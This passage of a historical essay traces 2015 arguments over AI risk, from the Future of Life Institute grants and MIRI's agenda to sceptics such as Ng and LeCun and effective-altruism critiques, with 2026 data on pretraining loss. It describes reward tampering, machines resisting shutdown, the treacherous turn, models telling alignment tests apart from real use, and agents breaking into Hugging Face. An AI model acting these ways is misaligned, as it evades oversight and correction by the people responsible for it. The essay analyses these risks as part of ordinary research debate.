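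This was good diplomacy, but it makes the signatures hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, and argued that there was cause for concern either way. Either well-qualified people were taking the danger seriously, or the people best placed to examine it had signed without doing so. Neither possibility describes people like Selman, who had helped with the document, knew what was in it and thought superintelligence a minor part of the subject. Dietterich and Horvitz also signed, and published their reservations later that year.

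### Musk's gift and the first grants

"Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said of the letter on 15 January, as Siegel reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). He agreed with them, so he was giving the institute $10 million for research. Most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy, according to CSER (2015), which had Musk as an adviser.

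The institute called for proposals and set aside $6 million for the first round. Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million. Open Philanthropy, which helped review the applications, thought good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000. It valued the competition partly because no earlier one had explicitly invited mainstream academics to work on the subject.

The institute announced 37 grant winners on 1 July, the week *Terminator Genisys* opened. In the press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), Tegmark complained that the Terminator story "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". The institute has variously given the total as $7.1 million, about $7 million or $6.5 million, and the amounts on its published list add up to about $6.7 million. That sum was more than five times MIRI's 2014 revenue,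 but most projects ran for several years.

The list consists of 32 research projects, four grants for conferences and education, and $1.5 million for a policy research centre under Bostrom, run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Russell for work on value alignment. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions. Dietterich received the same amount to help AI systems detect situations their designers did not anticipate. Other winners studied weapons, financial markets and the effect of AI on the economy.

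Only two of the 32 project titles include the word "superintelligence", although several other projects dealt with very capable or self-improving machines. Most of the work Musk was paying for had little to do with stopping a robot uprising. Critics soon asked who was funding the field and why.

Deep learning was somewhat under-represented, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the rules were partly to blame. Finalists had heard that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student.

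### MIRI's own agenda

MIRI was among the winners, with $250,000 for work that included simple mathematical models of corrigible agents. It chose its problems very differently from the other grantees. In the July 2015 post *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares of MIRI asked which problems would remain unsolved even if the task were far simpler than it is.

He asked how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible, and nobody knew. With unlimited computing power, a programmer can write a program that does well at any task where a device gives out scores. The program treats every possible program, up to some length, as a guess about how the device works. It discards the guesses that don't fit what it has observed and takes the actions that the remaining guesses predict will score best. But it uses only the predicted scores and ignores the rest of each guess, so if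 it can reach the device, its best plan is probably to break it open and set the score to the maximum.

The machine wouldn't be given a score for diamond, so it would need a picture of the world in which it could find the carbon atoms and check how they are bonded. It would also have to keep its concept of diamond after discovering that atoms are made of smaller particles. Soares compared the situation with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, and in 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play it perfectly, given enough time. No computer has played that way, but the programs that beat world champions decades later relied on the concepts he worked out.

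Soares distrusted testing for the same reason as Yudkowsky. He cited a 2002 experiment in which two researchers used an automatic search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting designs was a radio that picked up and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation would have missed this unless somebody had thought to include radio waves.

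Russell, Dewey and Tegmark built on existing engineering and included economists and lawyers, whereas MIRI began with an idealised machine and recruited people for their mathematics and computer science. Soares accepted that a safe design would be useless if people built something else, and that competitors would be tempted to cut corners. He called this a problem of global coordination and left it to others.

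Soares expected MIRI's theory to be useful whatever the design of advanced AI. So far this looks doubtful. Today's language models can discuss diamond sensibly, although no programmer told them how to represent a carbon atom. His worry that people would build powerful systems without understanding why they work has held up much better.

### What the money and the names changed

The institute reported that by April 2017 its grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) and thought that the programme had made safety research look more legitimate. An official of the National Science Foundation, a large public funder of American research, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for including similar language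 in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. But Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that some researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as AI safety. It thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow.

AI Magazine, the AAAI's journal, printed both the letter and the research priorities article in its winter 2015 issue. Six years earlier, an AAAI panel had advised researchers to tell the public why scientists felt comfortable about the long term. In the article, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark instead asked researchers to study how a machine might resist being switched off. They objected in the conclusion that people had been calling their agenda "anti-AI".

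## 2015: the objections that the concern is premature or mistaken

The January letter did not end the argument among AI researchers. Journalists who wanted a sceptic kept quoting Yann LeCun, who had signed the letter, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. By August Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, had answered so many critics that he made an index, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser 2015). It listed nine of his replies, each labelled with the objection it answered. Six were labelled "timelines", for how soon very capable AI might arrive, and three were labelled "malevolence confusion", his term for thinking that the worry is about machines turning evil.

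In December 2015, Ng and LeCun joined some of their opponents on a panel in Montreal at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference. The panel was part of a symposium called Algorithms Among Us and also included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, Thomas Dietterich, and Gary Marcus of New York University. The fullest accounts are Conn (2015), *The AI Wars*, and Krakovna (2015), *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. Conn and Krakovna both worked with the Future of Life Institute, which wanted more safety research and had helped organise the event, so they may have noticed agreement more readily than hostility.

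### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, a comparison newspapers often quoted. In a few hundred years a Martian colony might be crowded and polluted, and people might be dying there, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. In Montreal he used Alpha Centauri as the example instead of Mars. Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Mars remark at length (UFAI is short for unfriendly AI).

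Stuart Russell answered him in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought Mars was a bad comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

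Astronomers can predict when an asteroid will hit, though, and nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. Ng made this his main argument at the symposium. He said that even "superforecasters", the people with the best records at prediction, cannot predict more than five years ahead, so any longer forecast is useless. Shanahan replied that somebody who knows nothing about the world beyond five years cannot rule out human-level AI in 20. That seems right, and it also counts against Ng's own forecast of "hundreds of years".

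LeCun compared AI research to travelling through mountains in fog, where researchers could see some of the peaks between them and general AI but not how many more lay behind. He and Ng both thought another "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls for years or decades, was likely. Not knowing how many obstacles remain is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a date for general AI, but it isn't evidence that there are many.

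So anyone deciding in 2015 whether to start had to work with a spread of probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that human-level AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years and a 50 per cent chance within 40, and that learning to control it takes 20 years of research. If the chance climbs steadily between those dates, it rises by 1.6 points a year. Researchers who start at once finish in year 20, and the chance that human-level AI arrives before then is 10 + (5 × 1.6) = 18 per cent. If they start ten years later, they finish in year 30, and the chance is 34 per cent.

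So "probably not for decades" is a poor argument for waiting. Someone with these figures thinks there is a 50% chance that human-level AI is more than 40 years away, yet waiting ten years still raises the chance of being too late by 16 percentage points.

The delay matters only if the machines arrive between year 20 and year 30, because both groups of researchers would be too late for an earlier arrival and in time for a later one. The figures also don't account for whether the machines would be dangerous or whether the research would work. If uncontrolled machines had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the finished research had an even chance of preventing it, starting early would cut the risk by 0.16 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.8 percentage points. That is a large reduction if the catastrophe could kill everyone, but it is much smaller than 16 points.

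The calculation also assumes that the work takes 20 years whenever it begins, which Ng is unlikely to have accepted. If researchers with real machines to study could do the same work in ten years, the late starters would also finish in year 20, and starting early would have gained nothing. The argument about timing therefore depends heavily on whether early work is useful.

Legg's forecast has done much better than Ng's. In an old interview that Scott Alexander quoted on Slate Star Codex, Legg predicted a boom in AI around 2020 and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, and added that many people would not accept that it had happened. The boom came, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a recent model had begun producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Whether this makes the systems "human-level"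 depends on how that phrase is defined, and LeCun refused to use it in Montreal because he didn't know what it meant.

There are still sceptics. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, wrote one of the 2015 articles that provoked Alexander, quoting Ng and LeCun among other researchers. In November 2026 he argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts had projected, and that the gap is growing. He may well be right, but the forecasts he disputes have AI doing, by next year, work that takes a person years, whereas the sceptics of a decade ago were talking about timescales of centuries.

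### What a machine would want

LeCun disputed the danger itself. He said at the symposium that machines won't have people's basic instincts, "the drives that make humans do bad things to each other", and that he could think of no reason to build self-preservation or curiosity into them. The psychologist Steven Pinker was ruder, accusing people who imagine AI dystopias of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

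Other computer scientists had made the same point that year in essays about thinking machines for the website Edge. *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) collected passages from 32 of these essays. Roger Schank thought people need not worry that household robots would form a union, because servants who make trouble do so out of human needs, which computers lack. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, was discussing a separate question, how to punish a machine that breaks the law. He remarked that threatening it with execution would achieve nothing unless somebody had deliberately given it a wish to survive.

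Russell replied with instrumental convergence, arguing that nobody has to give a machine a wish to stay switched on, because staying on is a subgoal of any objective. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard had pointed out in Montreal that people who don't like what a machine does can reprogram it, but Russell thought a superintelligent machine would foresee any attempt to stop it.

Russell also answered the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell replied, much as Open Philanthropy had in 2015, that the program might understand and carry on anyway. Becoming more capable need not change a system's goals, just as a self-driving car that gets better at driving does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

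LeCun's point and Russell's are compatible, because a machine without instincts may still act to keep itself running. But "any objective" is too broad. A satellite navigation program has the objective of finding the shortest route, yet it doesn't take its own future into account because it plans only routes. Russell's reply applies to systems that act over long periods and can work out that somebody might stop them. Hardly anyone had built such a system in 2015. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so the reply applies to more systems than it did then.

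Both men also assumed that engineers decide what goes into a machine. LeCun said that AI would have destructive emotions only if people built them in, and Russell wrote about systems that pursue a fixed objective someone has specified. Pachocki says his company trains a system to predict an enormous amount of text, then uses other techniques to draw out abilities that nobody designed and that are hard to predict. This weakens LeCun's reassurance, because builders who don't choose a system's traits one by one can't be sure of leaving out the destructive ones. It also makes Russell's argument less exact, because nobody can write down the objective from which the subgoals are supposed to follow.

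### Limits that mathematics sets

Dietterich and Horvitz, then president and a past president of the AAAI, had a more technical reason to doubt the most alarming scenario, an intelligence explosion. They first published their views in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), a guest post on a computing blog on 26 January 2015, two weeks after the open letter. In the longer version for Communications of the ACM, they based their doubts on computational complexity, though they conceded that nobody had explored the possibility in depth with formal work.

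Peter Norvig of Google argued in his Edge essay that greater intelligence doesn't help with some problems because of their computational complexity, which is how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose a scheduling problem with *n* jobs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, and a computer can just manage 100 jobs in a day. A computer a million times faster can manage only 120, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. If no better method exists, greater intelligence doesn't help either. Norvig also described spending an hour reading the news about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one.

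Results of this kind apply to methods that must give the exact answer in every possible case, and much less to methods that give good answers in the cases people meet. Delivery firms cannot always find the best possible route, but they can find routes good enough to use. No computer can search chess to the end, yet computers beat every human player. Human brains work under the same mathematical limits, so the limits are no reason to expect machines to stop at our level. They do suggest that improvement may get steadily harder.

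In his Edge essay, Dietterich listed four things a system would have to do to set off an intelligence explosion. It would have to run experiments on the world, discover simplifying structures that let it avoid intractable calculations, design new algorithms and computing devices, and give those creations the autonomy and resources to do the same. The second step seems impossible if the complexity objection is right. Dietterich thought only the last step, reproduction with autonomy, was dangerous, and he couldn't rule out that enough repetitions would produce an explosion.

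He proposed limiting the resources given to any new system. He thought this was easy in practice, since engineers do it every day when they test a device, and he dismissed the "devious" machine that talks its way out as science fiction. This part of the essay has aged badly, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did not need to persuade anyone.

### What the loss curves show

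Mathematics doesn't settle whether progress must slow down, so people have looked for measurements. The most discussed ones came out in November 2026 and concern pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a model with a log-perplexity of *L* gives the correct next token a typical probability of e<sup>−*L*</sup>. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, which corresponds to 37 per cent. The model that began solving open mathematical problems scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent.

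Loss falls predictably, following a power law, as developers add computing power, data and model size (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). If the exponent were 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power would cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by another 11 per cent. If developers multiply their computing power by the same factor every year, the loss should therefore fall by a little less each year. Dietterich and Horvitz's argument would lead one to expect this kind of slowdown.

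OpenAI's figures show the opposite. Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a sample of the company's own code, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted lines to the results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when it reaches about 0.7. Getting there from 0.76 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

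An intelligence explosion, however, requires AI to be causing the speed-up. Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. He thinks an avalanche of discoveries about pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably begin as soon as 2027. He is well placed to make that forecast, but the data do not yet show such an avalanche.

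In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through, and that the test sample is small. He also points out that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models improved a great deal through later stages of training. So the figure of 7.1 partly reflects how flat the loss was in the earlier years, and the loss did not capture most of the progress made in them.

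Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has the same reservation. When Kaplan (2026) published the company's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he cautioned that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The loss can also never reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki doesn't know how low it can go, but he expects the curve to flatten as models approach the limit, while each small gain brings a bigger jump in ability.

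People who think AI is speeding up its own development often also point to Anthropic, whose pace of progress on a broad index of capabilities roughly doubled in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of notes that the blogger kept adding to long after 2024, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's pace had doubled in much the same way in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited AI assistants then because they weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same technique later.

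Direct estimates of how much AI helps AI researchers are rough. METR (2026) cites figures of about twofold from its own research and about fourfold from Anthropic's Mythos Preview report, and notes that both were published with cautions. Anthropic also found that its staff were adding eight times as many lines of code, but that is hard to convert into research output. In a survey in the Mythos report, four of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

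The modern complexity objection concerns the computing power that experiments need. In one version, many good ideas show their value only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. He thinks this does slow an explosion, but probably not by much, if companies measure their progress as he guesses they do. Dietterich and Horvitz were right to allow for "significant jumps in competencies", and nobody has yet shown an explosion, but the obstacles people now discuss concern budgets and experiments, and no theorem supports the sceptics.

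### Whether early work could be any use

"I don't know how to productively work on that," Ng said of evil AI. He couldn't see an open problem to work on, though some readers on LessWrong noticed that he hadn't denied the danger in saying so. His objection here is stronger than the one about Mars, and it doesn't depend on when such AI might arrive.

A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, suggested that AI safety research in 2015 would later look as silly as an attempt by Alan Turing to prevent computer hacking in 1945. Turing might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them. Alexander took this objection seriously in a second post. He was more than 95 per cent sure that people would eventually build AI so powerful that their survival depended on its goals, but he gave only about 50 per cent to the claims that useful research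 was already possible and that people should therefore begin.

Alexander answered that researchers could look for problems that affect whole classes of minds, and that nobody was proposing to write a conscience for a machine of 2075. One such problem was the incentive to tamper with one's own reward, which Russell and MIRI also described. For example, people with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. Alexander thought it would be very surprising if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal mathematics to make decisions.

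He was half right. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage of training, but his other main example, a hacker who controls an AI with threats in the style of Pascal's Mugging, assumes a machine that multiplies probabilities by payoffs. Today's language models do not choose their words that way.

Alexander also argued that waiting could mislead people. An AI that humans can still switch off has good reason to pursue its goal in ways they approve of, and it might change its methods once they could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Long testing can also miss problems that arise only with greater intelligence. Evolution tested brains for hundreds of millions of years without producing a defence against heroin, because no animal was clever enough to make any. Researchers have since observed something like the first part of the treacherous turn in laboratories. METR's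 *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looked fake. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave better in it, but the study doesn't show that models plan to change their behaviour afterwards.

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), written for other researchers, Jacob Steinhardt called the "too early" objection quite reasonable in the abstract, but he described problems that people already understood well enough to study. He thought that machine learning did not meet the ordinary standards of engineering, and that building an AI deserved at least as much care as building a bridge. Machine learning models were opaque, and nobody could say in advance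 where they would work. One program for recognising names in text was right 92 per cent of the time on one set of documents and 58 per cent on another that looked similar.

He was more tentative about whether AI needed precautions beyond good engineering. He counted only dangers that could affect a large part of the world's population. These included cyberattacks by small groups using AI, which would be hard to prevent because AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, needs no special raw material. Each danger seemed unlikely to him on its own, but the chance that at least one would occur might not be small. Cyberattacks were a good example, since Pachocki names cybersecurity and mathematics as fields where the newest models have transformative abilities.

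His most original argument was that values are harder to teach than facts. A machine with false beliefs will make wrong predictions and can detect the error, but nothing in the world corrects a machine with the wrong values. People can't supply the right values as training data, since they are often mistaken about their own values and don't live up to them. So he wanted research on how to infer values from unreliable evidence. He also proposed work on making a system's reasoning visible, on stating formally what a system should do (which nobody could do even for a program that transcribes speech), and on forecasting specific harms such as mass unemployment.

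For the first of these projects, Steinhardt, like the research priorities document, pointed to inverse reinforcement learning, citing a 2000 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng. Ng, who did not know how to work productively on evil AI, had therefore helped to invent one of the methods proposed for that work.

Legg brought a similar list to Montreal. He wanted researchers to study how to keep a system's goals stable, how to interrupt it safely and how to contain it, and to turn the thought experiments in *Superintelligence* into precise problems. He called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized", because the press made the danger sound imminent while hardly anyone worked on it. Marcus added that the AI of the day already posed security problems. The panellists also disagreed about interpretability, which was on Steinhardt's list. LeCun thought the main benefit of interpretable systems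 was robustness, which better learning methods would provide anyway. Percy Liang of Stanford answered that the rest of the world needs to know what these systems are doing, and Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted a definition of interpretability before anyone drew conclusions.

Six years later, Steinhardt helped write a new agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which grouped the work into making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering systems, and reducing the dangers of deploying them. The agenda still included fragility and opacity, which Steinhardt could cite as evidence that he had picked real problems, though Ng could reply that six years of work had not solved them. Even some people who wanted the research thought the early discussion had been of little help. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described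 most of it as "very hypothetical and speculative".

The value of the early research is hard to judge because nobody can rerun the decade without it. But the problem has turned out to be slow to solve. In 2026 Pachocki expected the methods for checking a model's alignment to get worse as models improve. He also doubted that safety research, even with AI's help, would move fast enough to let companies speed up pretraining as much as they could. This is evidence against leaving all the safety work until advanced AI exists. It would support starting in 2015 more strongly if the work done then had solved more.

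### How far apart the two sides were

In Montreal Ng said he was "actually glad" that other people were studying the ethics of AI. According to Krakovna, he thought someone should work on long-term safety, though it didn't appeal to him personally. He wanted to talk about unemployment. LeCun reminded the audience that the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine, and Ng and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson answered that technology now moves much faster. Conn came away thinking that the participants largely agreed that AI safety work should be done but disagreed about when to start.

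Alexander had reached this conclusion in May. He found that sceptics kept making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and he agreed with both. He wrote that both sides wanted a couple of bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic. He quoted Horvitz, whom the press tended to present as a voice of calm, telling an interviewer that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some time and effort. On the other side, Bostrom and Muehlhauser expected human-level AI later than the average researcher in Bostrom's poll.

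In the same post, Alexander listed 12 eminent researchers who took the subject seriously, ten of them living and the other two Turing and I. J. Good. The list shows, as he intended, that the worry had respectable supporters, but it is less reassuring than he made it sound. To be included, researchers needed only to have made strong statements about a coming "singularity" or about extreme risk, and several of the ten living researchers were not calling for AI to be controlled. Hans Moravec welcomed robots as humanity's heirs. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, warned against making "superintelligent slaves" and thought ordinary humans would inevitably matter less. They agreed with Bostrom that AI would be enormously powerful, which Ng doubted, but disagreed with him about what to want from it.

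LeCun's position also varied by occasion. He told one interviewer that people should design precautions, but said in a talk that they should discuss the problem and not act on it yet, partly because the public already exaggerated the risk. Alexander wanted far more than a couple of bright people. In the second post he ranked AI safety with curing diseases and detecting asteroids, and complained that a boxer had just earned ten times as much for one fight as the world had ever spent on AI safety. Ng thought a few researchers were enough, while Alexander saw them as a beginning, so their views could sound alike only while spending was very small.

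He did name the remaining disagreement, which was over whether AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months. He thought most AI researchers with opinions on the subject had not understood this possibility. Dietterich and Horvitz clearly understood it but doubted it.

The part of the agreement about restricting research has since collapsed. During the week of the Montreal conference, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory with a billion dollars in pledges. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that all the leading developers commit to a limit on how far the loss may fall, and not cross it until they are better at understanding and monitoring what their models do.

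## 2015 to 2016: the objection that the concern reflects its holders' class and ideology

LeCun and Ng argued about what future machines would do, but other critics focused on the people who were worried. These were largely programmers, philosophers and rich technology investors, and the critics suspected that they found the danger convincing partly because of their class and ideology.

### A weekend at Google

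Effective altruism is a movement that uses calculation to try to do the most good. Its followers compare charities by how much each dollar achieves, and in the early years they mostly recommended charities that fight poverty and disease, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out mosquito nets. From 31 July to 2 August 2015, the movement held a conference at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who shared the movement's aims, attended and explained in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) why he left worried.

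Matthews thought the movement had already saved lives. But he found it "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and increasingly attached to ideas that matched its members' class position and interests. It had started with global poverty and was moving towards paying for computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He thought computer science graduates had persuaded each other that the world needed more computer science. He wrote that the most hyped event of the weekend was a panel on AI risk with Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015).

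That September the philosopher Amia Srinivasan took up his account in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), in the London Review of Books. She looked at how effective altruists use expected-value reasoning, which works for mosquito nets because people have measured what nets do. She argued that the less certain the figures are, the more everyone falls back on common sense, and that the calculations can end up producing "exactly what we want to hear". She named Musk, Jaan Tallinn and the PayPal founder Peter Thiel as major donors to research on existential risk, and suggested that anyone would like to believe their own work had "overwhelming humanitarian significance".

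This explanation treats research on making AI more capable and research on keeping it under control as the same thing. Srinivasan wrote that the movement's answer to the danger was to put more money into AI research, without separating the two. Programmers would not obviously be flattered to hear that their work may wipe out humanity. The idea would flatter people who worked on safety, but there were very few of them. Scott Alexander guessed in Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) that more than a tenth of all living AI risk researchers had been to one friend's weekly dinner parties, at a table that seated six.

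### How much of the movement cared about AI

Effective altruists first disputed Matthews's picture of the movement. Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that people who concentrated on AI were a minority. Just before the panel that bothered Matthews, the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy. Hutchinson and her colleague also rejected the "rounding error" remark, arguing that even someone who cares mostly about the distant future should want to reduce poverty, because people who escape hunger and disease become better educated and more productive. But they accepted that the movement should become more diverse, and that there was "some truth" in the charge that it was self-congratulatory.

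Alexander, who had not been at the conference, cited the latest survey of effective altruists, in which 77 of 813 had given money to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. They ranked poverty first and AI fifth among ten causes. He thought even this exaggerated the interest in AI, because websites concerned with AI had done the most to publicise the survey. Of about thirty events on the conference programme, one was about AI and two were about existential risk in general.

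Alexander thought Matthews had been fooled by a kind of optical illusion. AI risk looked dominant because it had an equal place in this one setting and hardly any place elsewhere. He estimated that the world spent about $50 billion a year on global poverty and less than $5 million on AI risk. Someone urging others to donate to AI risk might therefore mean only that it deserved more than a ten-thousandth of the combined total.

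A commenter called Jiro pointed out that a cause can be "taking over" while it is still small, if its share is growing. Alexander bet that AI's share was falling, because people worried about existential risk had been among the movement's founders and it had recruited more widely since. He had only one year of survey data, so he couldn't check. He seems to have been wrong. Seven years later, the headline of MIT Technology Review's profile *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described the movement as one where "the far future counts a lot more than the present". Matthews, who still found it hard to write about the movement dispassionately, agreed in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022) that things had "gotten weird".

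The survey's respondents belonged to one movement with a surplus of young men in technology, yet they preferred malaria nets to MIRI by almost three to one. Their background evidently did not determine what they thought about AI. It may still have made them more likely to worry, since MIRI would surely have found far fewer than 77 donors among 813 people picked at random.

### Ten dollars for a wizard

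Matthews also objected to the logic of a response he commonly heard at the conference, that even a minute chance of preventing an AI catastrophe mattered more than poverty because 10<sup>52</sup> people might live in the future. He illustrated the problem with his own version of Pascal's Mugging, in which a wizard says humanity will go extinct unless you pay him $10 for a spell. He concluded that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything", in a passage that the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints.

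The figure came from Bostrom, who supposed that people might settle other solar systems and run human minds on computers. He gave this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being correct and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10<sup>20</sup> lives. But his figures give 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>-2</sup> × 10<sup>-20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives, ten billion times as many. Matthews and Srinivasan both repeated the smaller number. An error of that size made no difference to anybody's argument, which suggests that nobody was relying on the arithmetic.

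Matthews objected mainly to the probabilities, which he said were "literally just made up". If a gift of $1,000 to MIRI lowers the risk by 10<sup>-17</sup>, it saves an expected 10<sup>35</sup> lives and is a brilliant donation. If it lowers the risk by 10<sup>-66</sup>, it saves less than a trillionth of a life. He didn't believe anyone understood the danger well enough to tell these cases apart.

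Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that anybody can tell such probabilities apart, because nothing is ever as unlikely as 10<sup>-66</sup>. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when he is struck in quick succession by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bombing. A newspaper reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied for the presidency and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander put the combined probability of these events at 10<sup>-65</sup>, ten times the figure Matthews thought a donor might reasonably use for MIRI. He also said that people who worked on AI risk seldom relied on tiny probabilities. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had both rejected that argument, but the attendees who talked to Matthews evidently had not. Under his index of replies to critics, Muehlhauser remarked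 that he didn't really agree with Alexander's post either.

Spending on AI risk can be compared with spending on malaria without counting 10<sup>52</sup> future people. Srinivasan cites an estimate by William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, that $3,400 spent on mosquito nets saves one life. At that price, the $5 million a year that Alexander thought the world spent on AI risk would have saved about 1,470 people. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015, so the same money would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by one in five million.

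People can discuss that number without resorting to fantastical examples. But nobody could show whether a year of safety research lowered the risk by more or less than that, or at all. A hopeful donor and a doubtful one could each choose a believable figure, and no experiment could show who was right. Matthews was wrong to think that any number would do, but right that the answer depended on guesses. His point about class matters most here, because what people would like to be true easily influences guesses that nobody can check.

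Alexander answered the class argument by applying it to Matthews, who cared a great deal about animal welfare. On the same grounds, he argued, someone could tell Matthews to stop talking about chickens while families struggled on the minimum wage if he wanted anyone but white men to join. Alexander himself gave less than a third of his donations to AI-related causes, and when people asked whether they should give to them, he said he didn't know.

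### Vanity, money and God

Dylan Evans, a writer and company founder, was less polite than Matthews and called worry about unfriendly AI "the smart person's Kool Aid". In *The Great AI Swindle* (2015), one of that year's Edge essays, he accepted that superintelligent machines might be dangerous but thought other risks more pressing and more probable. He said clever people believed otherwise because it must be very rewarding to think of yourself as a possible saviour of mankind, and because some of those who made the argument had persuaded wealthy donors to pay them for it.

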